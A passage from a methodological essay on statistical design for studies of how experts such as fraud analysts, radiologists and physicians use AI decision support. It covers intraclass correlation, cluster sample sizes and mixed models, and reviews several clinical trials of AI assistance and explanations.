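With n = 500 and ρ = 0.05, an arm needs 500 × (0.019 + 0.05) = 34.5, so 35 analysts, if each makes 50 decisions. If each makes 167, which is about what the fraud analysts did per arm, it needs 28. More than tripling each analyst's workload reduces the number needed by seven. However many transactions each analyst judges, the number can't fall below 500 × 0.05 = 25.

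Adding transactions cannot replace adding analysts, because it only measures the same analysts more precisely. If chance has put several strong analysts in the explanation arm, that arm will look better whether each analyst makes 50 decisions or 5,000. At ρ = 0.05, one analyst's decisions never provide more information than 1/ρ = 20 independent decisions, and 167 decisions provide about as much as 18. Three analysts making 167 decisions each would therefore give an arm the equivalent of about 54 independent decisions instead of 500.

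With 28 analysts in each arm, the 2024 fraud experiment would have needed 196 analysts for its seven arms. Even a study with two arms, score alone and score with explanation, would need 56.

Hemming, Girling and colleagues (2011), in *Sample size calculations for cluster randomised controlled trials*, recommend checking this minimum first, because a study with fewer than n × ρ groups per arm cannot reach the intended power however many people it recruits within each group. Their example is a trial of support workers for new mothers in a region with 40 midwifery teams, 20 per arm. The trial aimed to detect a rise in breastfeeding from 40% to 50%, which would take n = 385 women per arm if women were randomised individually. Estimates of ρ from similar trials ranged from 0.005 to 0.07. At the lowest estimate, the minimum is two teams per arm, and 22 women from each of the 20 teams would be enough.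 At the highest, the minimum is 27 teams per arm, so the trial could not reach 80% power even with thousands of women per team. The smallest rise it could then reliably detect would be 12 percentage points, which would take 189 women per team.

The formula for k also assumes that everyone makes the same number of decisions. Hemming and colleagues give a version for groups of unequal size. If analysts' workloads had a standard deviation of half the average and every decision counted equally, the study would need 35 analysts per arm instead of 28.

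### What correlation to assume

The value of 0.05 is an assumption, and the number of analysts needed is very sensitive to it. The table gives that number per arm for n = 500.

| Decisions per analyst | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.05 | ρ = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 104 | 120 | 180 |
| 50 | 15 | 35 | 108 |
| 167 | 8 | 28 | 103 |
| No limit | 5 | 25 | 100 |

With 167 decisions each, the merchant needs either 8 or 103 analysts per arm, depending on ρ, which it probably doesn't know. With five decisions each, a wrong guess at ρ matters much less, because most of the uncertainty then comes from individual decisions. A study with many decisions per participant therefore needs a good estimate of ρ more than a short survey does.

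The size of ρ is easier to judge when expressed as variation in accuracy between analysts. If average accuracy is 80%, a ρ of 0.01 means that analysts' true accuracy has a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. The standard deviation is 9 points for a ρ of 0.05 and 18 points for 0.20. A standard deviation of 18 points would put many analysts below 65% and others close to perfect, which is hard to believe of professionals who do the same job under the same manager. For accuracy, a ρ between 0.01 and 0.05 therefore seems more plausible than 0.20.

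Decision times may have a higher ρ than accuracy. *From routine full-spine radiographs to decision-oriented Risser stratification* reports on three spine surgeons who each judged skeletal maturity on 50 X-rays. Without AI, they were right on 86%, 78% and 72% of the images and took an average of 35, 43 and 43 seconds per image. These figures give a ρ of about 0.01 for accuracy and about 0.67 for time. The value for time is high because each surgeon took almost the same time over every image, with a standard deviation of 3 or 4 seconds, so most of the variation was between surgeons. Fraud analysts' times vary far more from one transaction to the next, which makes ρ smaller.

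Three surgeons are too few to estimate ρ precisely. A rough 95% confidence interval for the ρ of their accuracy runs from 0 to about 0.5, which covers every column of the table. The calculation does show that a researcher should not use a ρ estimated for accuracy as the ρ for speed.

Other fields provide estimates of the intraclass correlation, but mostly for institutions. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* gives a typical range of 0.01 to 0.10 for teaching delivered to whole clinical sites or programmes. *Design and analysis of behavioral intervention studies* uses an earlier estimate of 0.054 for the treatment of tobacco dependence in primary care practices. These values reflect differences between institutions. Individual doctors could differ more, because a practice averages over several of them.

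Researchers often have to assume a range for the correlation between an individual expert's decisions. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* calculated power for correlations from 0.1 to 0.4 and set a target of 250 physicians. Such pessimistic values were practical because each physician judged only four to six patients. With five decisions each, the design effect is 1.4 at a correlation of 0.1 and 2.6 at 0.4, whereas with 167 decisions each it would be 18 and 67.

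Published values of "intraclass correlation" in this literature do not all measure the same thing. *Intricacies of human–AI interaction in dynamic decision-making for precision oncology* uses the term for how closely physicians agree about the same patients, so a high value means that physicians are alike, whereas a high ρ in the sample-size formula means that they differ. Putting an agreement score into the formula would give a meaningless result.

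The best source is a pilot study with the same task and the same kind of people. For *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025), the researchers fitted a model to data from 57 pilot participants, used it to simulate studies of 100 to 500 people, and counted how often studies of each size detected the effects they expected. Power exceeded 80% at 300 people, so they set 300 as their target. This method works well when participants are plentiful, but a 57-person pilot would need 19 times as many analysts as the merchant employs.

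Hemming and colleagues strongly discourage lowering ρ to make a sample look large enough. If the merchant has too few analysts at ρ = 0.05 and redoes the calculation with 0.01, the study will probably lack power and may miss a real effect. It is better to plan for several values of ρ and report what the study could detect under each.

### Counting decisions as if they were people

Suppose the merchant finds six analysts, gives three of them explanations, and has each judge 167 transactions. It then compares the roughly 500 decisions made with explanations to the roughly 500 made without, using an ordinary statistical test that treats each decision as if a different person had made it. This is the unit-of-analysis error, because the merchant randomised analysts rather than decisions.

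At ρ = 0.05 the design effect is 9.3, so the true standard error is about three times the one the test uses. If explanations had no effect, a test that should give a false alarm 5% of the time would give one about half the time. If each expert judged more transactions, the false alarm rate would rise, because the standard error the test uses would keep shrinking while the true one barely changed.

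A simple remedy is to calculate one average per analyst and compare the three averages in one arm with the three in the other. The test then has four degrees of freedom, the number of independent pieces of information left for estimating how much analysts vary. To be significant at the 5% level, a difference must be at least 2.78 standard errors, compared with 1.96 in a large sample. The merchant will seldom detect a difference with so few people, which accurately reflects how little six analysts can show. Hemming and colleagues cite guidance from Britain's Medical Research Council advising against trials with fewer than five groups per arm.

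### What comparing people with themselves gains

Randomising transactions avoids most of this problem because each analyst is compared with themselves. When Wang and Baiocchi made the decision-makers in their simulations differ more from one another, the error of the staggered design grew, but the error of the design that randomised decisions stayed the same.

In their simulations, people had different starting points but all responded to assistance according to the same rule. Real analysts can also differ in how much an explanation affects them, and this person-by-arm variation does not cancel. There are signs of it in the fraud study. Amarasinghe and colleagues interviewed the three analysts afterwards, and one said that if an explanation did not make sense, they would stop using the explanations and could work much faster. Another read the explanations carefully and double-checked them.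 An average slowdown could easily combine a large slowdown for one of these people with almost none for the other.

If J people each judge an equal share of the cases in both arms, the variance of the estimated effect is

(person-by-arm variance)/J + 2σ²/n

where σ² is now the variance of single decisions around each person's usual level and n is again the number of cases per arm. More cases shrink only the right-hand term. The left-hand term shrinks only with more people.

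The 16-second slowdown with TreeSHAP can serve as an example, assuming a case-level standard deviation of 100 seconds, an illustrative figure close to what the published p-value implies. With 500 cases per arm, the case-level part of the variance is 2 × 100²/500 = 40, so the standard error is 6.3 seconds. The test statistic, which is the effect divided by its standard error, is 16/6.3 = 2.5. This exceeds the threshold of about 1.65 for the study's 10% significance level, so the slowdown is clearly significant.

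If the effect also varies between analysts, with a standard deviation of 10 seconds (another illustrative figure), this person-by-arm variation adds 10²/3 = 33 to the variance. The standard error rises to 8.6 seconds and the test statistic falls to 1.9. The critical value also rises, because the merchant has to estimate the variation between analysts from only three people. With two degrees of freedom, it is 2.92 at the 10% level and 4.30 at the 5% level, so the 16-second difference is no longer significant at either level.

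With three analysts, even an unlimited number of transactions would leave the standard error at 10/√3 = 5.8 seconds and the test statistic at 2.8, just short of the critical value of 2.92. Seven analysts, each judging 167 transactions per arm as the three did, would give about an 80% chance of detecting a 16-second slowdown at the 10% level.

A user-level study would need about 48 analysts for the same 80% chance, assuming that analysts' usual speeds have a standard deviation of 20 seconds and that each analyst judges the same total of 334 transactions, now all in one arm. In this example, comparing analysts with themselves cuts the number needed from 48 to 7, though not to three. The saving depends on carry-over being small.

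The number of experts needed depends on how similarly they respond to AI. Each of the three spine surgeons became faster with AI, by about 10 to 12 seconds per image. Treating the three time savings as three observations gives a test statistic of about 15, which is significant even with two degrees of freedom (p < 0.01). Their accuracy rose by 2, 10 and 14 percentage points. The same test on these gains gives a statistic of 2.5 (p = 0.13), so the average gain of almost 9 points could be due to which surgeons took part. Some of the spread in accuracy gains is also chance, because each surgeon judged only 50 images. If these surgeons are reasonably typical, three were enough to draw a general conclusion about speed but not about accuracy.

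### These analysts or analysts in general

The two calculations for the fraud analysts, with statistics of 2.5 and 1.9, test different claims. Leaving out person-by-arm variation tests whether explanations slowed these three analysts on average, over transactions like the ones they saw. Statisticians call the analysts fixed in this case, because a repeat of the study would use the same people. Including the variation tests whether explanations slow fraud analysts in general, and treats these three as a sample of them.

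For the same reason, it is not in itself a unit-of-analysis error to randomise transactions and compare the pooled decisions, as Amarasinghe and colleagues did. They analysed the same unit they randomised. The error occurs when somebody uses the resulting p-value to support a claim about analysts elsewhere.

Many organisations are in between, because they have tested some of their staff and want to know about all of them. If J of N analysts take part, and chance decides which, the person-by-arm part of the variance becomes

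(1 − J/N) × (person-by-arm variance)/J

The variance from sampling analysts is zero when all three of a merchant's analysts take part, and only case-level noise remains. When three of twelve take part, it is three quarters of the full amount, so the merchant is almost as uncertain about the other nine as if the staff were unlimited.

A claim about only the people tested is enough for a merchant that has tested its whole staff, at least until it hires someone new. It can also refute a claim about everyone. If a vendor promises that its explanations speed up every analyst, one analyst who is reliably slower with them is a counterexample.

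The vendor needs a claim that covers more than the people tested, because it sells to analysts it has never met. So does a regulator that sets a rule for a profession, and so does a merchant with high staff turnover, whose tool may serve an entirely different team within two years.

### Mixed models and their limits

Researchers who want a general claim usually fit a mixed model, a regression that treats some of the differences in the data as random draws from a larger population. For decision times it could look like this:

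time = average + analyst's usual level + (average effect + analyst's deviation) × explanation + case difficulty + error

The explanation variable is 1 when the analyst sees an explanation and 0 otherwise. The random effects are each analyst's usual level, each analyst's deviation from the average effect of explanations, and the difficulty of each case. The variance of the deviations is the person-by-arm variation. A model that omits the deviations, as the regressions in the fraud study do, gives a standard error that is too small for a claim about analysts in general.

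The cases belong in the model because they are a sample too. *The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy* (Clark, 1973) criticised psychologists who tested many people on a few words and drew conclusions about language in general. Their statistical tests accounted for the sampling of people but not of words. *Statistical Power and Optimal Design in Experiments in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* (Westfall, Kenny and Judd, 2014) shows that if the number of test items stays fixed, adding participants generally cannot raise power above a ceiling that depends on the items.

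The sepsis experiment has the opposite problem to the fraud experiments, in which three analysts reviewed thousands of transactions. Its 228 physicians judged only six patients. The main analysis was a mixed model with random effects for both physicians and cases, which is the right general approach. The researchers do not describe a term that lets the effect of advice vary by case, although the quality of the advice differed between cases. Such a term would have been hard to estimate from six cases. The experiment is therefore much stronger evidence about how physicians handle these six patients than about how they handle complex sepsis in general.

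With few people, a mixed model can understate the uncertainty in its results. Suppose three analysts' true responses have a standard deviation of 10 seconds, as in the earlier example. The model estimates this figure from three noisy slowdowns. In about four out of ten such experiments, the slowdowns would be so close together that a standard method would estimate the variation between analysts as zero. The model would then give a standard error that suits a claim about these three analysts but is too small for a claim about all analysts, and a reader would take it as support for the broader claim.

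Even if a study measured each analyst's slowdown perfectly, three analysts would be too few to estimate well how much slowdowns vary across the profession. If the three slowdowns had a standard deviation of 10 seconds, a 95% confidence interval for the standard deviation across all analysts would run from about 5 seconds to more than 60.

In *Improving assessment of lesions in longitudinal CT scans*, three readers measured lesions with and without AI assistance. The researchers write that random effects for readers, patients and lesions allowed them to generalise to readers outside the study. The model makes this possible in principle, but it was Bayesian, so it combined the data with prior assumptions. With only three readers, the assumption about how much readers differ can strongly influence the result. Anyone using the study should check what that assumption was and whether the conclusion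 holds under a different one.

With only a handful of experts, reporting each person's effect with its own confidence interval is more informative. The merchant can then see whether all three analysts became slower or one became much slower. A test on the three individual effects, like the one for the surgeons, is also useful because it makes clear that the sample size is three.

### Small staffs, costs and lay substitutes

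Most organisations that use decision support don't have 56 experts doing the same job, let alone 196. Amarasinghe and colleagues say that randomising users is generally difficult because too few people have enough domain expertise. Recruiting from several organisations raises the number, but their analysts see different customers and follow different rules, so the study also has to allow for variation between organisations.

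Few experts respond, even when there are many to recruit. The sepsis researchers had two contact lists totalling 1,691 critical care physicians and offered $75 for a task that took a median of 18 minutes. Of these physicians, 247 (about 15%) took part and 228 completed the task. The project, which also included an evaluation of the AI on patient records, cost about $125,000, or nearly $550 for each physician in the analysis. Those who agreed were mostly academics, and all were willing to join a study about AI. A large sample reduces random error but does not correct for differences between volunteers and the rest of their profession.

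Costs also affect how many decisions each person should make. If recruiting an analyst costs R and each decision costs C, the cheapest number of decisions per analyst is

m = √[(R/C) × (1 − ρ)/ρ]

Suppose recruiting and training an analyst costs $300 and each decision costs $1. At ρ = 0.05, the formula gives about 75 decisions per analyst. An arm then needs 32 analysts and costs $12,000. With 167 decisions each, it would need 28 analysts and cost about $13,100; with 20 each, it would need 49 and cost about $15,700. A merchant with a fixed pool of analysts may still prefer more decisions per person, and a study of habituation needs them regardless of cost.

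The number in the formula is the number of people left at the end, and studies lose participants. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) tested models that first identify concepts people can understand and then base a prediction on them. Simulations put the required sample at 85 participants in each of four conditions, or 340 in total. One of the paper's two studies excluded 38 of 401 participants. The other excluded 209 of 551, and the exclusion rate was especially high in the condition without support.

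To fill that condition without recruiting more people, the researchers assigned the first 400 participants at random and the remaining 151 to whichever conditions were short of people. This kept the groups equal in size but weakened the comparison, because the late participants were not fully randomised and heavy exclusions in one condition may have left it with unusually diligent people. A merchant with few experts would not have 151 replacements, so it should plan for losses at the start and choose grounds for exclusion that cannot depend on the assigned condition.

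A study can recruit enough participants by using lay people instead of experts. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* paid its participants $5.60 plus a $1.60 bonus for a fact-checking task, about a tenth of what the sepsis researchers offered each physician. However, results from lay people may not apply to experts, because the effect of assistance can depend on what people already know.

Even professionals differ in skill and in how much AI helps them. In *Improving pediatric hip fracture detection using deep learning*, five clinicians looked for fractures in children's X-rays. Their AUC without AI ranged from 0.711 to 0.874, with the two senior radiologists scoring highest. The three less experienced readers gained most from AI, and their average AUC rose from 0.735 to 0.818. A study with only junior readers would have overestimated the benefit for senior ones, and lay people know far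 less than junior doctors. Someone who has never reviewed a card payment may rely on a fraud score that an analyst would question, and may be unable to judge whether the features in an explanation matter.

Lay people can help to test the software, find confusing instructions and estimate how long the task takes, but they cannot supply the missing value of ρ. They may differ from one another much more than trained analysts do, or much less if they all guess. A study of experts planned with a value of ρ estimated from lay people could therefore be several times too large or too small.

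## What studies with many experts have tested

Fraud analysts are scarce, but researchers can recruit dozens or even hundreds of medical experts. Three studies from 2023 and 2024 and two from 2026 did so with different designs.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues gave hospital clinicians AI predictions with or without explanations (*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, 2023). Yu, Moehring and colleagues studied which radiologists benefit from AI (*Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, 2024). Groh, Badri and colleagues tested AI suggestions on dermatologists and primary-care physicians (*Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones*, 2024).

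The first of the two 2026 studies is a trial by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues, in which physicians in Pakistan used the language model GPT-4o. Its preprint is titled *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*. In the second, GOLDEN BRIDGE II, Zhang, Ding, Jing and colleagues assigned whole Chinese hospitals to a decision-support system for stroke (*Effect of a clinical decision support system on stroke care quality*, 2026).

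| Study | Unit assigned | People and cases | Conditions compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jabbour and colleagues | Clinician | 457 clinicians, 6 AI-assisted cases each | AI alone; AI with explanation |
| Yu and colleagues | Case, within each radiologist | 140 radiologists, 60 cases each | No AI; AI probabilities |
| Groh and colleagues | Physician | 1,118 physicians, about 13 images each on average | Less accurate AI; more accurate AI |
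| Qazi and colleagues | Physician | 58 physicians | Conventional resources; the same plus GPT-4o |
| Zhang and colleagues | Hospital | 77 hospitals, 21,603 patients | Usual care; decision-support system |

Of the five, only the study by Jabbour and colleagues separates the effect of an explanation from the effect of the AI's prediction.

### Heat maps and biased predictions

Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians vignettes, short case descriptions of patients in hospital with acute respiratory failure, which included symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. The clinicians judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause. They assessed two vignettes without AI. For six more, the researchers randomly assigned 231 clinicians to see AI predictions alone and 226 to see predictions with explanations. The explanations were heat maps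 on the X-ray that marked the areas the model relied on, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

In three of the six vignettes, the prediction came from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. One model predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for any patient aged 80 or over. Its heat map highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, rather than the lungs.

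Without AI, clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows how many percentage points their accuracy rose or fell from that baseline, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Predictions | AI alone | AI with heat map | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) | +1.5 |
| Biased | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) | +2.3 (−2.7 to 7.2) |

In the top row, the gain from AI is half again as large with heat maps as without them. Both gains are statistically significant, but a rough calculation from the two intervals puts the difference between them somewhere between −2 and +5 points, so heat maps may have added nothing.

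The bottom row shows that heat maps are not a sufficient safeguard, because clinicians who had them still lost about 9 points to the biased models. But the heat maps may have helped, since the interval for their contribution extends to 7.2 points, almost two thirds of the loss without them. Jabbour and colleagues therefore go a little too far when they conclude that explanations "did not mitigate" the harm.

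Healthcare Dive reports that nearly 67% of the clinicians were unaware that AI models can be systematically biased, so many may not have seen a highlighted collarbone as a warning. Training might change that, but the study did not test whether it does.

The researchers randomised clinicians rather than vignettes, so exposure to the heat maps could not affect the control arm's answers. The comparison with baseline is weaker because the study's description suggests that the unassisted vignettes always came first. If so, practice may account for part of the 2.9-point gain. Clinicians also saw both standard and biased predictions, and those who noticed the bias may have trusted the standard predictions less too.

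The large sample did not make the estimate especially precise. The 95% interval for the heat maps' effect on biased cases extends about 5 points either side. The interval for accuracy in the 2024 fraud study is about as wide, with only three analysts. They made 3,500 decisions, while the 457 clinicians assessed at most 2,742 vignettes with AI. Because Jabbour and colleagues recruited so many people across 13 US states, their result applies to hospital clinicians of the kind who volunteer for such a survey, whereas the fraud result applies only to the three analysts studied.

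### When explanations and advice are wrong

Jabbour and colleagues also suggested that text might work better than images. *Fool Me Once?* (2024) compared text explanations, heat maps and both together in a clinical decision-support task where both the AI's advice and its explanation could be wrong. Explanations with many errors hurt people's performance when the advice was correct, and correct explanations misled people into accepting wrong advice.

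The average effect of explanations depends on how often the AI is wrong in the sample of cases. If a study includes only correct advice, anything that makes people agree with the AI more often will improve their decisions. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* acknowledges that it has this limitation. The merchant should include transactions with misleading scores and report the results for those transactions separately.

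Few recent studies assign experts to the same AI with or without an explanation. The closest is *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, a randomised experiment published in April 2026. In it, 101 US radiologists with an average of 13.6 years of experience each diagnosed 20 real patients from a brief description and at least one scan. The experiment compared formats of explanation written by a language model, so its results can help a hospital choose a format but not decide whether to show an explanation at all.

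Other researchers have the same experts judge each case again with an explanation added. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans without AI, then with its prediction, then with a heat map as well. Their accuracy was 82.5%, 87.7% and 88.5%. The gain from the prediction was significant, but the further gain from the heat map was not. The heat map always came last, when the surgeons had already considered the scan twice. That order should have favoured the heat map, so the extra 0.8 points are weak evidence that it helped.

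*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* used the same sequence for insulin doses. In ten cases, the researchers replaced the explanation in the last step with a faulty one, without telling the clinicians. This is a useful check for blind trust, but ten cases are too few to measure it well.

The review rated only eight of the studies it assessed (15.7%) as at low risk of bias. One of them randomly assigned 118 people to three kinds of explanation, but the participants were not experts.

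### Differences between radiologists

Yu and colleagues needed many experts because they wanted to know which ones benefit from AI. Their 140 radiologists estimated the probability of 15 findings on chest X-rays, such as a collapsed lung or an enlarged heart. The researchers measured how far each estimate was from a reference probability, on a scale from 0 to 100. A group of 107 radiologists read 30 cases with AI and 30 others without it. The remaining 33 read the same 60 cases both with and without it.

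The average benefit was close to zero, but it varied a lot between radiologists. AI reduced the error by an average of 0.47 points in the half with the better results and increased it by 0.36 points in the other half. The researchers pulled each radiologist's estimate towards the average, so these figures already allow for some of the noise in individual results.

Experience did not explain the variation. Yu and colleagues tried to predict each radiologist's benefit from whether they had more than six years of experience, specialised in chest imaging, and had used AI tools before. Radiologists with higher predicted benefit improved by 0.07 points (95% interval −0.24 to 0.38), and those with lower predicted benefit by 0.09 points (−0.23 to 0.41).

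This rules out experience as a strong predictor in this setting, but not as a moderate one. By a rough calculation, the difference between the two groups has a margin of error of about 0.45 points either way. The better and worse halves of the sample differed by 0.83 points, which is about the largest gap that splitting the radiologists in two could produce. Experience could account for up to half of that gap without the study detecting it.

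Skill was no better a guide to who benefited from explanations, although a careless analysis would have suggested it was. Suppose two of the merchant's analysts both get 80% of transactions right in the long run. On 30 transactions without explanations, the first happens to get 21 right (70%) and the second 27 (90%). The merchant then gives them explanations that have no effect, and both get about 80% right on the next 30. The first seems to have gained 10 points and the second to have lost 10. The merchant might conclude that explanations help weaker analysts, but both only returned to their usual accuracy.

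This is regression to the mean. When Yu and colleagues used the same unassisted cases to measure skill and benefit, each extra point of unassisted error was associated with about 0.3 points more benefit, a highly significant result. When they measured skill on some cases and benefit on others, the relationship was no longer significant. The merchant can likewise rank analysts on one set of unexplained transactions and use a separate set to calculate their gains.

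The AI's errors were a better predictor. When its probability was within 20 points of the reference, radiologists' error fell by 0.68 points (0.49 to 0.87). When it was off by more than 80 points, their error rose by 16.8 points (9.4 to 24.3), although that estimate is based on only 371 judgements. Yu and colleagues warn against inferring a psychological mechanism from this pattern, because the size of the AI's error is correlated with other features of a case. Unlike experience, AI error can be studied with only a few experts, if they judge enough cases.

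### Other evidence on experience

Other studies also fail to show that less experienced people reliably benefit more. In the experiment by Groh and colleagues, whether primary-care physicians gained more than dermatologists depended on how diagnoses were scored. The less accurate of two AI systems raised the share of correct leading diagnoses by 9 points in both groups, from 27% to 36% among dermatologists and from 13% to 22% among primary-care physicians. When a correct diagnosis anywhere on the physician's list counted, primary-care physicians gained 30 points (17% to 47%) and dermatologists gained 23 (37% to 60%).

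The effect of the AI's suggestions also depended on the patient's skin tone. Generalists were less accurate on dark skin than on light skin, and the suggestions widened this gap by 5 points, even though the AI was about equally accurate on both. The researchers found no significant widening among dermatologists. Only a study with many generalists and many dermatologists, each judging images of light and dark skin, could have found this pattern.

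*Deep Learning for Chest X-ray Diagnosis* compared 111 radiologists by seniority. All read 50 X-rays without AI and then 50 with it. Their average score rose from 597 to 619, and their time per X-ray fell from about 66 to 39 seconds. Everyone used AI second, so practice may explain part of both changes. The differences between groups are more informative, because practice would not affect them if it helped every group equally. Junior radiologists gained 20 points, intermediate ones 25 and senior ones 17, so the gains did not rise or fall steadily with seniority.

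The same results show why researchers shouldn't compare groups by their p-values. Junior radiologists gained 20 points and seniors gained 17, but only the seniors' gain was significant. Someone who looked only at significance would conclude that AI helps only senior radiologists.

In the earlier study of hip fractures in children, the less experienced readers did gain more from AI, but there were only five readers, so the merchant should not assume that novices need explanations more than veterans do. Yu and colleagues recommend measuring each person's response to AI directly, on cases like those in their real work, which a merchant with three analysts can do without recruiting anyone.

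### Physicians learn how good their AI is

Of these studies, the experiment by Groh and colleagues provides the clearest evidence that past cases affect how experts use AI. Physicians looked at a photograph of a skin disease and gave up to three diagnoses. If the AI's diagnosis differed from theirs, they saw it and could ignore it, add it to their list or make it their leading diagnosis. They then learned the correct answer.

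The researchers randomly assigned each physician to one of two AI systems. The first was right on 47% of images. The second was right on 84%, because the researchers had replaced 65% of the first system's wrong answers with correct ones. They told the physicians that the AI was imperfect but not how often it was right.

The two systems made the same prediction on 236 of the 364 images. Dermatologists changed their diagnoses in response to these predictions 40% of the time with the less accurate system and 47% of the time with the more accurate one (p = 0.009). Primary-care physicians did so 54% and 61% of the time, respectively (p = 0.001). Since the predictions were the same, the difference probably comes from what the physicians had seen their system do on other images.

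This is carry-over, and it appeared in an experiment where each physician made only ten diagnoses. If the researchers had chosen the system at random for each image, every physician would have seen a similar mix of good and bad advice, and this difference would have disappeared. The feedback, which the fraud analysts lacked, probably mattered a great deal.

The more accurate system increased the share of correct leading diagnoses by a further 8 points (p = 0.002, which implies an interval of roughly 3 to 13). Part of that gain came from better suggestions, and part probably came from physicians being more willing to accept them. A hospital that replaces its system would get both effects, but a study that randomised images would have measured mainly the effect of better suggestions.

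Groh and colleagues measured the effect of having an AI at all by comparing each diagnosis before and after the AI's suggestion. Physicians could change a diagnosis only by accepting the suggestion, so a second look at the photograph can't explain the gain. But physicians who know help is coming may put less effort into their first answer. The experiment had no group without AI, so it can't show whether this happened.

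The order of the buttons also mattered. When the button for changing the leading diagnosis was at the bottom rather than the top, accuracy with AI was 12 points lower for dermatologists and 7 points lower for primary-care physicians. The difference for dermatologists was larger than the 9-point gain from the less accurate AI. To compare two explanations, the merchant should therefore keep the rest of the screen the same.

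### AI against no AI

The two 2026 trials tested whether experts with AI do better than experts without it. Like the anaesthesiology study, they cannot isolate the effect of an explanation, however many experts take part.

LUMS, the university in Lahore where Qazi works, reports that physicians who used GPT-4o had an average diagnostic reasoning score of 71%, compared with 43% for those with conventional resources. A language model typically gives its diagnosis and reasons together, so the researchers would have needed a third group that saw only the diagnosis to measure how much of the 28-point difference came from the reasons.

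The trial also does not show whether training helps physicians use a language model, because it had no untrained group for comparison. According to the trial's registration, *Diagnostic Reasoning With and Without AI Support* (Akhtar, 2025), all participants would complete at least ten hours of training on using GPT-4o, writing prompts and evaluating its output. Testing this would require assigning some physicians to use GPT-4o without the training.

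Other recent trials have the same gap. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, physicians included the right diagnosis among their top three in 65% of 120 consultations without AI and 75% of 140 with it. The adjusted difference was 12.3 percentage points (95% interval 2.7 to 22.6). Everett, Bunning and colleagues ran a trial with 70 clinicians in which the clinician and the AI first assessed the case separately, and the AI then wrote a synthesis. The synthesis is arguably a kind of explanation, but isolating its effect would also require its own control.

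GOLDEN BRIDGE II had the most realistic setting of the five studies. Zhang and colleagues assigned 38 hospitals to the decision-support system and 39 to usual care. The hospitals enrolled patients who arrived within seven days of an ischaemic stroke, a stroke caused by a blocked blood vessel. After three months, patients in hospitals with the system had a lower risk of a new vascular event, such as another stroke. The American Heart Association's *GOLDEN BRIDGE II* (2024), a summary of the first results, also reports better quality of care.

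The trial tested whether patients fare better after hospitals adopt the tool, which is what matters most to a health service. Assigning whole hospitals prevented doctors who had the tool from influencing the control group through what they told colleagues. With 77 hospitals, the result doesn't depend on a few unusually good teams.

However, the trial doesn't show which part of the system helped. According to the American Heart Association's summary, the intervention was multifaceted and the trial was open-label, meaning that people knew which hospitals had the system. Some of the benefit may have come from the extra attention to stroke care that a new system brings. To test explanations separately, the researchers would have had to divide the 77 hospitals into three groups of about 26 and look for what would probably be a smaller difference.

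### Short sessions and artificial cases

Apart from the hospital trial, these studies recruited many experts by asking little of each one. Groh and colleagues paid physicians a nominal fee and designed the task to be fun. About a quarter of the dermatologists and primary-care physicians failed an initial attention check or gave fewer than ten diagnoses. The main results were similar when the researchers included those who stopped early, but the participants were still volunteers who liked the idea of the task.

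The cases were also simpler than real ones. Groh and colleagues' physicians had one photograph and could not ask the patient anything. Without AI, even the dermatologists listed the correct diagnosis only 38% of the time, which left a lot of room for improvement. A dermatologist who can examine the patient may need the AI less. In Jabbour and colleagues' experiment, half of the AI-assisted vignettes included biased predictions. This was an efficient way to study bias, but clinicians would respond differently to a system that was rarely wrong and that they had come to trust over several months.

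None of these sessions was long enough to show what happens after months of use. The clinicians saw six AI predictions, most of the radiologists in Yu and colleagues' study read 30 cases with AI, and most of the skin-disease physicians gave ten to a dozen diagnoses. Yu and colleagues say they could not examine whether radiologists became better at using AI over time because conditions were randomly assigned. Random assignment need not prevent this if researchers record the order of the cases, but 30 assisted cases per person would have left little time for habits to change.

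Only 51 of the 274 trials that Wang and Baiocchi reviewed examined the effects of repeated exposure. Such an analysis needs people whose history includes only one arm, and assigning each person to an arm provides this. But many researchers stop before those histories are long enough to matter, or never compare early decisions with late ones. A user-level study that lasts half an hour still requires recruiting many experts, but it doesn't measure long-run effects, which are the best reason to recruit so many.

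Short sessions also give only imprecise estimates of how much explanations help each individual. If an analyst makes 30 decisions with explanations and 30 without, at about 80% accuracy, the standard error of that analyst's gain is about 10 percentage points. With 167 decisions in each arm, as in the fraud study, it is between 4 and 5 points. Yu and colleagues could show that radiologists differ in how much AI helps them because they had 140 radiologists, each judging 15 findings per case. To decide whether Ana should see explanations, the merchant needs many more decisions from her.

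## Designs that combine both levels

Besides randomising each transaction or assigning each analyst to a fixed arm, the merchant can move analysts between arms every few days or weeks, randomise two things at different levels, or vary how often each analyst sees an explanation. Some of these designs work with a single expert, and others need hundreds.

### Interleaved cases

In an interleaved design, each person judges a random mixture of explained and unexplained cases. Of the 52 trials in Wang and Baiocchi's review that randomised decisions, 46 worked this way. The design needs only one expert, as in Dane County. To use this design, the merchant first fixes the list of transactions and divides it among its analysts at random. It then splits each analyst's list into runs of ten and randomly picks five transactions in each run to be shown with explanations.

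The runs of ten keep practice and fatigue from favouring one arm. Suppose analysts speed up steadily from 60 to 40 seconds per transaction over 1,000 transactions. If the first 500 come with the score alone and the last 500 with explanations, the explanations will seem to save 10 seconds per transaction even if they have no effect. The fraud experiments had this weakness. With runs of ten, the average positions of the two arms differ by at most five, so the same trend can distort the result by at most a tenth of a second.

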